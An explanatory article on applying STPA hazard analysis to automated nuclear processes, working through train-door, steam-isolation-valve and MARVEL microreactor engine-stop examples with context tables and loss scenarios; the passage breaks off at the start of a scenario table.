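# Using STPA to find unsafe control actions in AI-automated nuclear processes

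## How STPA works

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a method of hazard analysis, which looks for ways a system could cause harm before it does. The analyst draws the system as a set of control loops, in which a person, program or organisation gives commands to a process and gets information back. The analyst then works out, for each command, the conditions under which giving it or failing to give it would lead to harm. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), developed the method, and engineers have applied it to aircraft, spacecraft, railways, missile defence and nuclear plants. The official handbook, by Leveson and Thomas (2018), divides the work into four steps: define the losses and hazards, model the control structure, identify the unsafe control actions, and identify the loss scenarios.

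STPA treats artificial intelligence (AI) in a nuclear plant as another controller, its term for anything that issues commands to a process. The analyst can ask the same questions about an AI that moves control rods as about a human operator who moves them, and can do so before anyone has decided how to build the AI. It is less clear whether the answers are as useful when the AI has learned its behaviour from data, so that nobody ever wrote down the rules it follows.

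### Accidents in which nothing breaks

STPA is based on a model of how accidents happen, the System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes (STAMP), which Leveson published in 2002. Thomas (2020) summarizes the model in *Introduction to STPA*: "Accidents are caused by inadequate control." In STAMP, safety means keeping a process within limits, such as a minimum distance between aircraft or a maximum pressure in a deep-water well. Someone or something has to enforce these limits, and an accident happens when the enforcement is absent, mistaken or late. This can happen because a part breaks, but it can also happen when every part works.

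Leveson and Thomas use the Mars Polar Lander as an example. The spacecraft had to switch off its descent engines as soon as it touched the ground, which it detected with sensitive sensors in its legs. These sensors also gave false signals when the legs unfolded. This was expected behaviour, but nobody put it into the software requirements, perhaps because the software was not supposed to be running at that point of the descent. The software engineers had started it early to even out the load on the processor. The program treated the false signals as a landing and cut the engines 40 metres above the surface. No component clearly failed, since the sensors behaved as expected and the program met its requirements.

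The same kind of problem can involve people, as it did when a Tupolev airliner landed in Moscow in 2012. Thrust reversers slow an aircraft by directing engine thrust forwards. Because they are dangerous if they open in flight, the aircraft's software blocks them until it detects weight on the wheels. The touchdown was soft, there was a crosswind, and the switches on the wheels did not register the landing. The pilots assumed that the reversers would open as usual and raised engine power to stop sooner. The aircraft accelerated and hit a highway embankment.

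Long before STPA, engineers had methods for analysing accidents that begin with a fault. Fault tree analysis starts from an unwanted event, such as an accidental missile launch, and works backwards to the combinations of component failures that could produce it. Failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) works forwards, from each way a single component can fail to the effect on the system. Hazard and operability analysis (HAZOP), which comes from the chemical industry, applies guidewords ("more", "less", "reverse") to quantities such as flow or pressure to find dangerous departures from the design intention.

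These methods work well for what they were designed to analyze. In *Extending and Automating a Systems-Theoretic Hazard Analysis for Requirements Generation and Analysis*, a dissertation written under Leveson, Thomas (2013) acknowledges that fault trees have been very successful with physical components that fail in well-known ways, so successful that other kinds of accidents now stand out. Software is harder to analyze this way because it does not wear out. If a program does something dangerous, the instruction was there from the start, and there is no failure rate to look up. Some analysts put software into a fault tree as a single box labeled "software error", which gives programmers no idea what to avoid.

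A drawback of STPA is that it produces no probabilities, whereas a fault tree with failure rates gives the probability of its top event. Leveson and Thomas defend this by arguing that software and people do not fail at random the way valves and relays do, so a probability for them would mean little. They also hold that STPA finds everything the older methods find and more, which is an empirical claim that needs its own evidence.

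### Losses and hazards

Thomas's dissertation takes a deliberately simple system through the method: a controller that opens and closes the doors of a train. (The dissertation counts two steps where the handbook counts four, because it treats the first half of the work as preparation. The content is much the same.)

The analysis begins with losses, the outcomes that those responsible for the system refuse to accept. For the train doors these are all injuries: someone falls out of the train, a closing door hits someone, or someone cannot get out during an emergency. From the losses Thomas derives three hazards:

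- H-1: the doors close on a person in the doorway.
- H-2: the doors open while the train is moving or is not in a station.
- H-3: passengers or staff cannot get out in an emergency.

A hazard is a state of the whole system that leads to a loss under worst-case surrounding conditions. The definition separates what the designers can control from what they cannot. Leveson and Thomas give the example of a nuclear plant releasing radioactive material. Whether the release kills anyone depends partly on the wind and on how near the closest town is. They call the release the hazard because engineers can do something about it, unlike the wind.

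The definition also excludes individual parts from the list of hazards. "The door sensor fails" is a possible cause of H-1, and an analyst who lists it as a hazard has started looking for broken parts before considering anything else. Inverting a hazard gives a first safety constraint, a requirement that rules the hazard out, such as "the doors must not close on a person in the doorway."

The rest of the analysis depends on which losses the analyst lists at the start. If the train doors stay shut at an ordinary stop, passengers miss their station, but this counts as safe under Thomas's list, which does not include inconvenience as a loss. An operator who cares about inconvenience has to add it.

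### The control structure

The next task is to draw a diagram of who commands what. The simplest diagram is a single loop. The controller sends a control action, which is a command such as "open doors". An actuator carries out the command on the physical process, here the doors. Sensors detect the result and send feedback to the controller.

A controller has a process model and a control algorithm. The process model consists of what the handbook calls the controller's "beliefs" about the state of the process, and the control algorithm uses those beliefs to choose a command. In a conventional program, the beliefs are little more than the values of certain variables. A human controller's process model is a mental picture of what the machine is doing, and the control algorithm is a mixture of training, procedures and past experience.

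The hazards determine what the door controller needs in its process model. For H-1, it needs to know whether someone is in the doorway. H-2 adds whether the train is moving and whether it is at a platform, and H-3 adds whether there is an emergency. A controller missing any of these four pieces of information can avoid the corresponding hazard only by luck. Checking for this information takes almost no effort, needs no detailed design, and works the same way whether the controller is a guard with a button or a computer.

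In real systems, these loops form a hierarchy. Air traffic control instructs the flight crew, the crew sets the automation, and the automation controls the aircraft's physical systems. The automation is therefore a controlled process for the crew and a controller for the physical systems. An arrow in the diagram means that a command can be sent along that path, but the command may not arrive or be obeyed. Analysts can sometimes find a flaw from the diagram alone, such as two controllers that can send contradictory commands to the same component when neither can detect the conflict.

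### Unsafe control actions

An unsafe control action (UCA) is a control action that leads to a hazard in a particular context. The context is the conditions under which the controller gives or withholds the action. For example, a train's door controller is meant to open the doors, but the same command can kill someone if the train is moving. STPA recognises four ways a control action can be unsafe, and the table gives examples of each from Thomas.

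| How the command is unsafe | Open doors | Close doors |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | An emergency requires evacuation (H-3) | The train is about to move off (H-2) |
| Given | The train is moving (H-2) | A person is in the doorway (H-1) |
| Given at the wrong time or in the wrong order | Too late after an emergency begins (H-3) | Too early, while passengers are still boarding (H-1) |
| Stopped too soon or applied too long | Opening stops partway in an emergency (H-3) | Closing stops before the doors are fully shut (H-2) |

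The last row applies only to commands that have a duration. An aircraft's brake command can start at the right moment after touchdown and still be unsafe if it ends before the aircraft has slowed down. If the designers use separate "start braking" and "stop braking" commands, the same problem appears as a "stop braking" command that comes too early.

Leveson and Thomas call the four categories "provably complete", apparently because a controller either gives a command or does not, and a command that it gives has a beginning and, if it lasts, an end. A command of the wrong strength, such as too little braking, counts as a variety of "given". However, early uses of STPA did not include "applied too long", which was added in 2011 after a more systematic procedure had turned up UCAs that nobody had found before. Complete categories also do not guarantee that the analyst will find every UCA, because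 the analyst still has to think of the contexts. Thomas concedes that any procedure depends on the user's ability to pick the variables that matter.

Thomas makes the search for UCAs more systematic by giving them a formal structure and using context tables. In a context table, the analyst checks one control action against every combination of the relevant conditions. For the "open" command, Thomas uses three conditions with two values each, giving eight combinations. Merging the ones in which a condition makes no difference leaves five rows.

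| Train | Emergency | Position | Unsafe to open? | Unsafe to open late? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving | No | Any | Yes | Yes |
| Moving | Yes | Any | Yes | Yes |
| Stopped | Yes | Any | No | Yes |
| Stopped | No | Away from platform | Yes | Yes |
| Stopped | No | At platform | No | No |

In the row for a fire on a moving train, opening the doors causes H-2 and keeping them shut causes H-3. Thomas marks opening as unsafe, but no table can settle this conflict. The solution lies outside the door controller, in letting passengers walk through to the next car and having the brake controller stop the train. The row for an emergency on a stopped train reveals a different problem. If the train has stopped between stations, H-2 as worded rules out opening the doors, yet the table rightly allows it. An analyst who noticed this would go back and reword H-2. Such revisions are an expected part of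 STPA, which the handbook describes as iterative.

Context tables are a brute-force method, as Thomas admits, because each additional condition with two possible values doubles the number of combinations. This hardly matters for train doors, but for a plant with dozens of relevant conditions, the analyst needs software or has to group conditions under broader headings.

Two rules about UCAs matter a good deal when the controlled process is a reactor. First, the context of a UCA has to describe actual conditions, not the controller's beliefs, because a false belief is a cause and belongs to the next step. Second, a UCA stays on the list even if another safeguard would probably catch it. Leveson and Thomas argue that the safeguard might be out of order or might not suit the situation, and that no engineer would design a controller to give dangerous commands just because a backup exists. An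 analyst therefore has to list an AI's unsafe commands even if other equipment would shut the reactor down.

Analysts rewrite each UCA as a safety constraint on the controller, in a form that programmers can implement and testers can check. For example, "the controller gives the close command while a person is in the doorway" becomes "the controller must not give the close command while a person is in the doorway".

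### Loss scenarios

The final step looks for ways the constraint could be violated, because writing it down does not enforce it. A loss scenario describes why a UCA would occur or why a safe command would not take effect.

The door might close on a passenger because the controller's hardware failed, its algorithm was wrong, or another controller sent it a bad instruction. Thomas picks out another cause, a false process model. The controller gives the close command because its process model shows that the doorway is clear. A full explanation must also include what made the model false. A sensor may have failed, or its signal may have arrived late or corrupted. Everything may also have worked as designed, but the designers never provided a signal from the doorway. A search confined to component failures would find a broken sensor but could easily miss this design omission.

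The context tables help to sort false beliefs by how dangerous they are. A controller that wrongly believes the train is at a platform may open the doors onto the track. Thomas suggests designing the controller to assume that the train is away from a platform whenever the sensor sends no signal. But if the train is actually at a platform and a door has closed on someone, a controller that believes the train is elsewhere may fail to reopen the door. Thomas's list of process model flaws includes this false belief as a cause of a different UCA. A default that is safe for one command in one context can be unsafe in another, and this is easy to miss without the tables.

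Sometimes the process model lacks a variable altogether. *STPA Guide* (Berger, 2024), a report from the Finnish research centre VTT, describes an autonomous vehicle that drives at 30 km/h in an area closed to people, a speed its designers consider safe. Bad weather makes the road slippery and lengthens the braking distance. If the process model does not include the state of the road, the vehicle keeps its speed and may crash even though every part works.

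The remaining scenarios start from a correct command. The controller orders the doors to open during a fire, but they stay shut, perhaps because the fire has disabled the actuator or an object has jammed the door. Each possible cause leads to its own requirement, such as an actuator that withstands fire. The emergency signal can fail in less obvious ways. A smoke sensor may have stopped working after years without detecting anything, or battery fumes may overwhelm a gas sensor. Thomas's remedies include regular testing and a manual emergency lever.

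Much of this step rests on judgement. Thomas shows that software can generate the outline of a scenario from the context tables ("emergency exists, but the controller receives no signal"), but people have to supply the reasons. Berger finds the handbook rather vague about how to do this. Leveson and Thomas do warn against the common mistake of writing a bare list of factors such as "sensor failure" and "loss of power", because it hides how factors combine and turns the analysis back into an FMEA.

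### A pressurised water reactor

The *Reactor Concepts Manual* from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) explains how a pressurised water reactor works. Fission in the core heats water, which pumps drive round a closed primary circuit under high pressure. In the steam generator, this hot water flows through many tubes and boils the water of a separate secondary circuit around them. The tube walls keep the radioactive primary water apart from the secondary water. The steam turns a turbine, condenses and returns to the steam generator. A control system holds the plant near its intended state. For example, when pressure in the primary circuit rises, a spray of cooler water condenses some of the steam in a vessel called the pressuriser, and when pressure falls, electric heaters boil more water there. If the pressure keeps falling and reaches a set limit, the protection system trips the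 reactor, shutting it down at once. The control rods, which stop the chain reaction, are fully in the core within "a handful of seconds", according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Energy Activist Toolkit #11*. The protection system can also start safety equipment such as emergency cooling. Operators in the control room monitor all of this and can trip the reactor by hand.

An STPA diagram of such a plant therefore has at least three controllers acting on one process: the control system, the protection system and the operators. For the first step, Thomas's slides propose four losses (harm to people, contamination of the environment, damage to the plant, lost power generation) and three hazards (release of radioactive material, operation outside the plant's limits, shutdown). Shutdown is a hazard because lost generation is one of the losses, so a trip, the most protective command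 in the plant, counts as a UCA when nothing is wrong.

The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979 fits the scheme closely. According to Thomas, a relief valve had stuck and the reactor was losing coolant, but a lamp in the control room made the valve appear closed, and a level indicator showed more water than there was because steam had collected in the core. The operators switched off the emergency cooling pumps. In STPA terms, a false process model led them to give a stop command in a context that made it unsafe. A fault tree could have included the valve because it had failed, but the lamp and the level indicator were both working to specification.

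## Closing a steam valve in a digital reactor

When something breaks in or near a steam generator, the plant may have to close a valve on the steam pipe to cut the generator off from the turbine. Thomas's 2013 dissertation uses the command to close this valve as its main nuclear example. Thomas had a small grant from the NRC for this work and help from Francisco Luiz de Lemos, a nuclear engineer in Brazil. The example plant is a generalised version of the Evolutionary Power Reactor (EPR), a pressurised water reactor in which all the control systems are digital, including the protection system.

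This case involves no AI, since the valve can be closed by a human operator or several conventional programs. But the dissertation shows every step of the analysis, and most of the result depends on how the valve affects the plant, regardless of who or what closes it. An AI with authority to give the same command would face the same dangerous situations.

### What the valve does

The main steam isolation valve is normally open, so that steam can carry the reactor's heat to the turbine. Three kinds of damage can make it necessary to close it:

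- A tube ruptures inside the steam generator. Radioactive primary water mixes with the secondary water, and the steam generator may overfill and push water into the steam pipe, where it can damage the turbine.
- The feedwater pipe, which supplies the steam generator, leaks. The steam generator loses pressure and may run dry.
- The steam line leaks. Too much steam escapes and cools the reactor too quickly, and other systems may overcompensate by raising its reactivity.

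A relief valve that opens at the wrong time lets steam escape, with much the same effect as a broken pipe.

Closing the valve stops the steam generator from cooling the reactor properly, so other equipment has to take over, such as the emergency core cooling system or the plant's other steam generators. Thomas groups this equipment under "other support systems", referred to here as backup cooling. It is adequate if it can replace the steam generator's normal cooling.

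From the same four losses as for any pressurised water reactor, Thomas here derives four hazards:

- H-1: release of radioactive material.
- H-2: reactor temperature too high.
- H-3: equipment operated beyond its limits.
- H-4: reactor shutdown.

H-1 covers any release from the primary circuit, however small, so a ruptured tube counts even if the contamination has reached only the secondary water.

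### Four controllers and a priority module

Four controllers can order the valve to close. The operator can do it by hand, and the protection system does it automatically when it detects certain kinds of damage. The diverse actuation system is a backup in case the protection system has a problem. The non-safety controller mainly relays the operator's commands and returns feedback.

The controllers send their commands to a priority module, not directly to the valve. The module picks one controller according to a pre-programmed setting and forwards its command to the actuator. The operator can reach the module directly or through the non-safety controller, but the second route requires changing the priority settings by hand first. Thomas points out that this could be a problem in an emergency.

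The priority module is itself a controller in the STPA sense because it determines which command reaches the valve. Its feedback comes from a sensor that measures torque on the valve to detect whether it has closed. Pressure, temperature and steam flow readings go to the upstream controllers instead, so the priority module can select which command to send but cannot check whether that command suits the state of the plant.

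### A UCA in four parts

The formal structure that Thomas gives each UCA is a four-tuple, an ordered list of four items:

(SC, T, CA, Co)

SC is the source controller, T the type, CA the control action and Co the context. One example for the valve is:

- SC = operator
- T = provided
- CA = close the valve
- Co = tube ruptured, no leak in either pipe, backup cooling inadequate

T has only two possible values, "provided" and "not provided". Other ways a command can be unsafe, such as coming too late, have to go into the context or extra columns of the table. Thomas prefers to replace timing words with a physical condition where possible. For instance, an analyst might write that a space station's robotic arm captures a spacecraft "too early". If the danger is that the spacecraft's thrusters are still on, the analyst should write that instead, because engineers can design a safeguard against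 running thrusters but can do little about a hazard described only as "too early".

The context consists of conditions, each pairing a variable with a value, such as "steam line: leaking". It has at most one value for each variable. To count as a UCA, a tuple must also lead to at least one of the listed hazards. *Safety Analysis in the Era of Large Language Models* (2023) treats this link to the hazards as a fifth part of the standard form.

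Once the analyst has listed the controllers, commands, variables and values, a program can generate every possible combination. It usually cannot identify the hazardous ones, because early in a project nobody has a complete model of how the plant behaves. Thomas leaves this to engineers, who only have to delete the harmless combinations. The valve has 32 combinations per controller, since the command can be given or withheld in each of 16 contexts. *From STPA to Safe Behavior Models* (2024) still uses one context table per control action and names a software tool, PASTA, that supports these tables.

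### Sixteen contexts

Four conditions are relevant to the valve: the states of the steam generator tube, the feedwater pipe, the steam line and the backup cooling. Each has two values, so a table of every combination has 16 rows. Thomas uses one table for closing the valve and another for not closing it. The table below combines them.

| Row | Tube | Feedwater pipe | Steam line | Backup cooling | Hazards if closed | Hazards if not closed |
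|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Intact | Intact | Intact | Adequate | H-4 | None |
| 2 | Ruptured | Intact | Intact | Adequate | None | H-1 to H-4 |
| 3 | Intact | Leak | Intact | Adequate | None | H-2, H-3 |
| 4 | Intact | Intact | Leak | Adequate | None | H-2, H-3 |
| 5 | Ruptured | Leak | Intact | Adequate | None | H-1 to H-4 |
| 6 | Intact | Leak | Leak | Adequate | None | H-2, H-3 |
| 7 | Ruptured | Intact | Leak | Adequate | None | H-1 to H-4 |
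| 8 | Ruptured | Leak | Leak | Adequate | None | H-1 to H-4 |
| 9 | Intact | Intact | Intact | Inadequate | H-2, H-4 | None |
| 10 | Ruptured | Intact | Intact | Inadequate | H-1 to H-4 | H-1 to H-4 |
| 11 | Intact | Leak | Intact | Inadequate | H-1 to H-4 | H-2, H-3 |
| 12 | Intact | Intact | Leak | Inadequate | H-1 to H-4 | H-2, H-3 |
| 13 | Ruptured | Leak | Intact | Inadequate | H-1 to H-4 | H-1 to H-4 |
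| 14 | Intact | Leak | Leak | Inadequate | H-1 to H-4 | H-2, H-3 |
| 15 | Ruptured | Intact | Leak | Inadequate | H-1 to H-4 | H-1 to H-4 |
| 16 | Ruptured | Leak | Leak | Inadequate | H-1 to H-4 | H-1 to H-4 |

In row 1, nothing is wrong with the plant. Closing the valve is still a UCA because it shuts the reactor down for no reason. In row 9, the plant is also undamaged, but the backup cooling could not take over, so closing the valve would both shut the reactor down and overheat it.

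In row 2, a tube has ruptured and backup cooling is adequate. The "hazards if closed" entry is empty because closing the valve is the right response. The table assesses the command in its context, and a dangerous situation does not by itself make a command unsafe. Leaving the valve open leads to all four hazards. These include shutdown, even though a rupture shuts the reactor down anyway, because contamination and turbine damage would keep the plant out of service for longer.

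Timing also matters in row 2. If the valve closes too late, radioactive water has already spread. If it closes while pressure in the steam generator is still high, the pressure rises further and may damage equipment or force open a relief valve. For a leak in the feedwater pipe or steam line, the controller can close the valve at once, without waiting for the pressure to fall.

A table with a complete set of rows can still contain wrong cells. For a feedwater leak with adequate backup cooling, Thomas lists shutdown as a hazard of closing the valve late but not of never closing it, and the two entries are hard to reconcile. The dissertation recommends recording the reason for every cell, including the harmless ones, and a reviewer could use those reasons to settle such questions quickly.

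### When both choices are hazardous

In rows 10 to 16, something has ruptured or is leaking, and the backup cooling is inadequate. Both closing the valve and leaving it open are hazardous.

Thomas gives a formal test for such conflicts. Let HP be true when providing a command causes a hazard, HNP when not providing it causes one, and R when the controller is required to give the command. A safe controller has to satisfy two conditions for every hazard H:

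- HP(H, SC, CA, Co) ⇒ not R(SC, CA, Co)
- HNP(H, SC, CA, Co) ⇒ R(SC, CA, Co)

The first rule forbids a command in any context where giving it causes a hazard (HP), and the second requires the command in any context where withholding it causes a hazard (HNP). If HP and HNP are both true in the same context, R would have to be both true and false, so no controller can satisfy both rules. A program can find these contexts by searching the tables before anyone has written control software.

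Sometimes giving the command causes one hazard and withholding it causes another. The designers may then be able to rank the hazards and accept the lesser one, although Thomas would prefer that they change the design. If both choices cause the same hazard, the dissertation calls this a fundamental design flaw. All seven valve conflicts meet this stricter description, since overheating and equipment damage appear on both sides in every row. Ranking the hazards therefore does not help much. The engineers need to know which choice overheats the reactor less, or later, but the table records only whether a hazard occurs.

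Thomas consulted nuclear engineers and regulators and found that previous safety analyses of the valve may not have covered these seven cases, though the dissertation does not report a systematic search of those analyses. The group then agreed on provisional answers. In row 10, where the tube has ruptured but both pipes are intact, it chose to leave the valve open. This contaminates the secondary circuit and will require costly repairs, but it preserves as much cooling as possible. In rows 11 to 16, the group chose to close the valve as a temporary measure, because a pipe is leaking and an open valve could let the steam generator lose its water and eventually its ability to cool.

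The answer for row 10 differs from existing designs, whose controllers ignore the state of the backup cooling and may close the valve automatically after any rupture. This doesn't show that the existing designs are wrong, because Thomas presents both answers as assumptions for specialists to review. The analysis did establish that someone has to make the choice, and Thomas says the best one might depend on details such as the type of rupture or the pressure in the steam generator.

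With the conflicts resolved, the controller has to close the valve in 13 of the 16 contexts. The rule reduces to one line:

Close if the feedwater pipe leaks, OR the steam line leaks, OR (the tube has ruptured AND backup cooling is adequate).

Thomas also summarises the result as six UCAs:

1. The controller does not close the valve when there is a rupture or leak and backup cooling is adequate.
2. The controller does not close the valve when either pipe leaks and backup cooling is inadequate.
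3. The controller closes the valve when the tube has ruptured and backup cooling is inadequate.
4. The controller closes the valve too early, while steam generator pressure is high.
5. The controller closes the valve too late after a rupture or leak.
6. The controller closes the valve when there is no rupture or leak.

The second and third UCAs contradict each other if read literally. If the tube has ruptured, the steam line is leaking and backup cooling is inadequate, the second UCA requires the valve to close and the third requires it to stay open. The third should apply only when the tube and steam line are both intact, but the sentence omits this condition. The one-line logical rule does not have this problem, so a programmer should work from it and use the sentences as an explanation.

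### What the controller has to know

The train door controller needed certain information to avoid each hazard. Thomas generalizes this into a rule that a controller's process model must include every variable that appears in its hazardous contexts. An analyst can use the table to check whether an existing controller has the information it needs, or to determine what feedback a new one will need.

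To operate the valve, the controller needs data on the state of the tube, the feedwater pipe, the steam line and the backup cooling. Existing controllers do not use data on the backup cooling, so they cannot distinguish row 2, where the valve should close, from row 10, where the group would leave it open. The analyst can find this gap without reading the controllers' software.

The same check would work on an AI. If it received no information about backup cooling, it could not learn to treat the two rows differently unless some other input happened to differ between them. Training it to imitate existing controllers would not help, since they do not distinguish between the rows either.

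The controller needs correct values for its variables as well as the right variables. It has to infer a tube rupture from pressures, water levels and radioactivity, because no instrument measures it directly. In Thomas's illustrative example, the controller concludes that a tube has ruptured if the water level in the steam generator is too high or the water is radioactive. A mistake in this inference leads to an unsafe command even if the rule for closing the valve is correct. The dissertation therefore analyses the inference and the closing rule separately, then combines them into requirements that refer directly to sensor readings.

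### How the tables grow

Sixteen rows are easy to review. But the number of rows is the product of the number of values each variable can take, so ten variables with three values each would give 3¹⁰ = 59,049 rows for a single command. Tables for real plants grow quickly. When Thomas replaces the four broad conditions with eight more detailed ones, such as the reading of a radioactivity sensor or whether emergency feedwater is running, the table has at least 256 rows.

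The main remedy is to start with broad categories. "Backup cooling" stands for several complicated systems, but the decision to close the valve depends only on whether together they provide enough cooling. Continuous quantities also need broad categories. A train's speed can take any value, but "stopped" and "moving" are enough for its door controller. The values must still cover every possibility, so a door that can be half open needs a value for that state as well as "open" and "closed".

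Software can do much of the remaining work. An engineer might enter the rule that closing the valve without adequate backup cooling risks overheating the reactor, and a tool would apply it to rows 9 to 16 at once. The tool can also report rules that contradict each other and rows that no rule covers. Thomas reports using a few such rules to fill tables with hundreds of rows. For more detailed tables, the analyst defines how each broad condition depends on the sensor readings, and a program generates the detailed rows from the small table. The program can then reduce the detailed table to a short logical rule, so people do not have to read the table itself.

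Analysts can also reuse a table. To extend the analysis to a plant with four steam generators, Thomas changes "tube ruptured" to "tube ruptured in steam generator 1" and counts the other three generators as part of the backup cooling. The table for each of the other valves differs only in the generator number.

Analysts can instead examine only some of the rows. *A comprehensive safety engineering approach for software-intensive systems based on STPA* (2016) uses *t*-way combinatorial testing, which selects a small set of rows in which every combination of values of any *t* variables appears at least once. With *t* = 2, five rows are enough to cover every pair of values in the valve table, but they can miss a hazard that depends on more than two conditions. Row 10 differs from its neighbours only through the combination of all four conditions, and a five-row selection could easily leave it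 out. For learned controllers, analysts can also search large sets of contexts by simulation.

None of these techniques can add a variable that nobody thought of. The valve table is complete only for its four conditions, which do not include steam generator pressure, although the fourth UCA depends on it. By the dissertation's own advice about "too early", pressure should have had its own column, which would have doubled the table to 32 rows. The table also has no column for whether the plant is starting up. According to the appendix, a low water level during startup may not call for closing the valve at all.

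Thomas suggests deriving the variables from the hazards to make omissions less likely. A context table also lists the chosen variables at the top of the page, so a reviewer can see what is missing.

### Why the valve might open or close at the wrong time

The dissertation's appendix covers the causes of each UCA separately for the operator, the protection system and its backup. Replacing the operator with an AI would leave the context table unchanged, but analysts would need to redo this causal analysis because different controllers go wrong for different reasons.

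In several scenarios, one problem hides another. A ruptured tube normally raises the water level in the steam generator. If the feedwater supply has a fault at the same time, the level may stay almost constant, so the operator and the protection system do not get the expected sign. Automatic equipment that is working correctly can also hide a rupture by compensating for it. The pressuriser heaters may restore the lost pressure in the primary circuit, or another system may replace the lost water. Either action delays the protection system's response.

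The operator may also notice a possible rupture but decide to wait, because an unnecessary shutdown costs money, management may discourage it, and the protection system is supposed to handle such events. But in the design that Thomas studied, radioactivity alone does not trigger the protection system, and the design relies on the operator to intervene in some cases. The operator may therefore wait for the protection system to act in a case that the design leaves to the operator. Thomas suggests making radiation in the steam line a major indicator of a ruptured tube, so that the protection system can respond sooner.

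The new rule for row 10 has risks of its own. An operator who follows it will leave the valve open after a rupture if the backup cooling seems inadequate. If the cooling is actually adequate, this is the wrong decision, and the simpler rule of closing the valve after every rupture would have prevented it. Each variable added to a controller's process model gives the controller another belief that can be false. Anyone adopting the rule needs to know how reliably the plant can measure its backup cooling.

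In other scenarios, the command is correct but never takes effect. Debris may jam the valve, or the nitrogen that pushes it shut may have lost pressure. The priority module may have the wrong settings, or ignore a new command while it finishes checking the actuator. It may also receive a false signal that the valve has already closed, and so not forward the command.

In one scenario, the protection system sends the priority module an interlock, a signal that blocks other commands, and then stops working. The interlock stays active because the protection system has not released it. When the backup system detects damage and orders the valve to close, the priority module does not accept the command. Although the plant has two independent systems for closing the valve, both rely on the priority module, so the failure of one can disable the other.

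The appendix includes detailed scenarios like this one, but it also repeats entries such as "sensor failure" and "manufacturing defects" for one controller after another. The later STPA handbook warns against such bare lists. Developing scenarios still seems to be less systematic than identifying UCAs. Thomas (2025), in *Developing STPA Scenarios*, quotes a complaint: "The UCA process works well, but the scenario process feels ad-hoc." He proposes giving scenarios a formal structure similar to that of UCAs.

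The case study analyzes only whole modules, because the grant did not fund an analysis of the circuits inside them. Thomas suggests that designers could prevent the priority module from ignoring a command to close the valve by fixing its priority settings permanently and designing its logic to always obey such a command, whoever sends it. With this design, however, an operator in row 10 could not keep the valve open for cooling if the protection system closes it after any rupture, as existing controllers may do. Thomas warns in general terms that designers must check each solution against the other safety constraints, and this one fails that check unless the protection system also takes backup cooling into account.

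## Stopping an engine on the MARVEL microreactor

After Thomas's valve study, the search for causes remained the least orderly part of STPA. One way to organise it is to sort loss scenarios by where in the control loop the trouble starts: in the controller's own behaviour, in the feedback it receives, on the path its commands take, or in the controlled process. In *FY25 Security Inclusive Model-Based Systems Engineering Project*, Eggers, Sinha Roy and colleagues (2025) used these four headings to analyse a single command, "Engine STOP", for a small reactor that Idaho National Laboratory, a US government research centre, is building. The controller is conventional software with fixed limits, so this case, like the steam valve, contains no AI.

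### The reactor and its engines

MARVEL (Microreactor Applications Research, Validation and Evaluation) is a test reactor designed to produce 85 kilowatts of heat, enough for 10 to 15 kilowatts of electricity according to Nuclear News' *MARVEL team shares lessons learned through microreactor development* (2026). A liquid alloy of sodium and potassium carries heat out of the core without pumps, because the hot metal rises and the cooled metal sinks. Four control drums stand around the core, each with one side that reflects neutrons and another that absorbs them. In a trip, the drums turn their absorbing sides inwards and a rod drops into the centre of the core.

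In the design that Eggers and colleagues analysed, a secondary coolant circuit passes the reactor's heat to four Stirling engines, which generate electricity. A Stirling engine contains a sealed gas, here helium, which drives a piston back and forth by expanding when heated and contracting when cooled. The hot end of each engine dips into the secondary coolant, and a water circuit cools the other end. Because the engines remove heat from the reactor, starting or stopping one changes the reactor's temperature.

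Each engine has its own control unit, which regulates the water pumps and stops the engine if a sensor measures water flow below 20 litres a minute. The plant's control system also sends a stop command after a reactor trip, operators can send one from a control room in another building, and anyone standing at the engine can press a stop button on a local panel. A single industrial computer links all four control units to the control room.

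### Six unsafe control actions

Eggers and colleagues found six UCAs for the command:

| How "Engine STOP" is unsafe | Context | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | Water flow has fallen below 20 litres a minute | Engine damage |
| Not given | The reactor has shut down | Reactor overcools |
| Given | The reactor is at power | Reactor heats up and trips |
| Given too early | Reactor power has not yet fallen to a specified level | Reactor heats up and trips |
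| Given too late | Water flow has fallen below 20 litres a minute | Engine damage |
| Given too late | The reactor has shut down | Reactor overcools |

Overcooling is the most serious result. After a trip the core produces far less heat, but a running engine keeps removing it. The metal around the primary coolant may then cool so fast that it cracks or deforms. Eggers and colleagues warn that the damage could release radioactive material or keep the reactor shut for a long time while engineers replace the damaged parts.

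The list is less systematic than Thomas's tables. Thomas advises replacing timing words with physical conditions, and doing this for "too early" would make the fourth UCA almost the same as the third. Each of the six UCAs also considers only one condition. If the water flow fails while the reactor is at power, the first UCA requires the engine to stop and the third forbids it. A context table would have given this conflict its own row. The conflict is easier to settle than the valve conflicts because the two choices lead to different results, and most owners would presumably accept a trip to save an engine. The control unit's low-flow rule already implements that choice, but the analysis does not discuss it.

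### An engine that keeps running after a trip

Without a STOP command, an engine runs until its hot end cools to a threshold temperature. This threshold may be far below the reactor's intended operating temperature of 500 to 550 °C. In *Power Generation System Testing*, Baker, Johnson and colleagues (2026) ran an engine in a bath of molten salt, and it shut itself off at about 130 °C.

Eggers and colleagues give 14 scenarios in which the engine keeps running. They propose three engineering remedies for all of them:

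- Better tracing of requirements to tests, so that engineers check throughout the project that a trip signal really stops the engine.
- A second, separately wired circuit with which operators can stop the engine by hand.
- An intermediate cooling system that can isolate the reactor's coolant from the engines.

The table's last column lists the remedies they add for particular scenarios. Inspection and monitoring are engineering remedies, and the others are cybersecurity remedies.

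| Scenario | Accidental cause | Deliberate cause | Additional remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Controller behaviour** | | | |
| Control unit has a design flaw | Poor programming | Supply chain attack, malware | None |
| Control unit has the wrong settings | User's mistake | Sabotage of the settings | Restrict access to the unit and the maintenance laptop |
| Control unit wears out or fails | Age, harsh surroundings | None | Inspection and monitoring |
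| **Feedback** | | | |
| Nothing sends the trip signal to the unit | Poor programming of the link | Malware | None |
| Trip signal does not arrive | Wiring or network fault | Denial of service | Divide and monitor the network |
| Trip signal is wrong | Data corruption | Spoofing | Divide and monitor the network |
| Engine does not report its status | Engine fault | None | Inspection and monitoring |
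| Engine status does not arrive | Wiring fault, panel set to "Local" by mistake | Denial of service, panel set to "Local" on purpose | Lock the panel; divide and monitor the network |
| Engine reports "off" while running | Data corruption, poor programming | Spoofing, malware | Restrict access to the unit and laptop; divide and monitor the network |
| **Control path** | | | |
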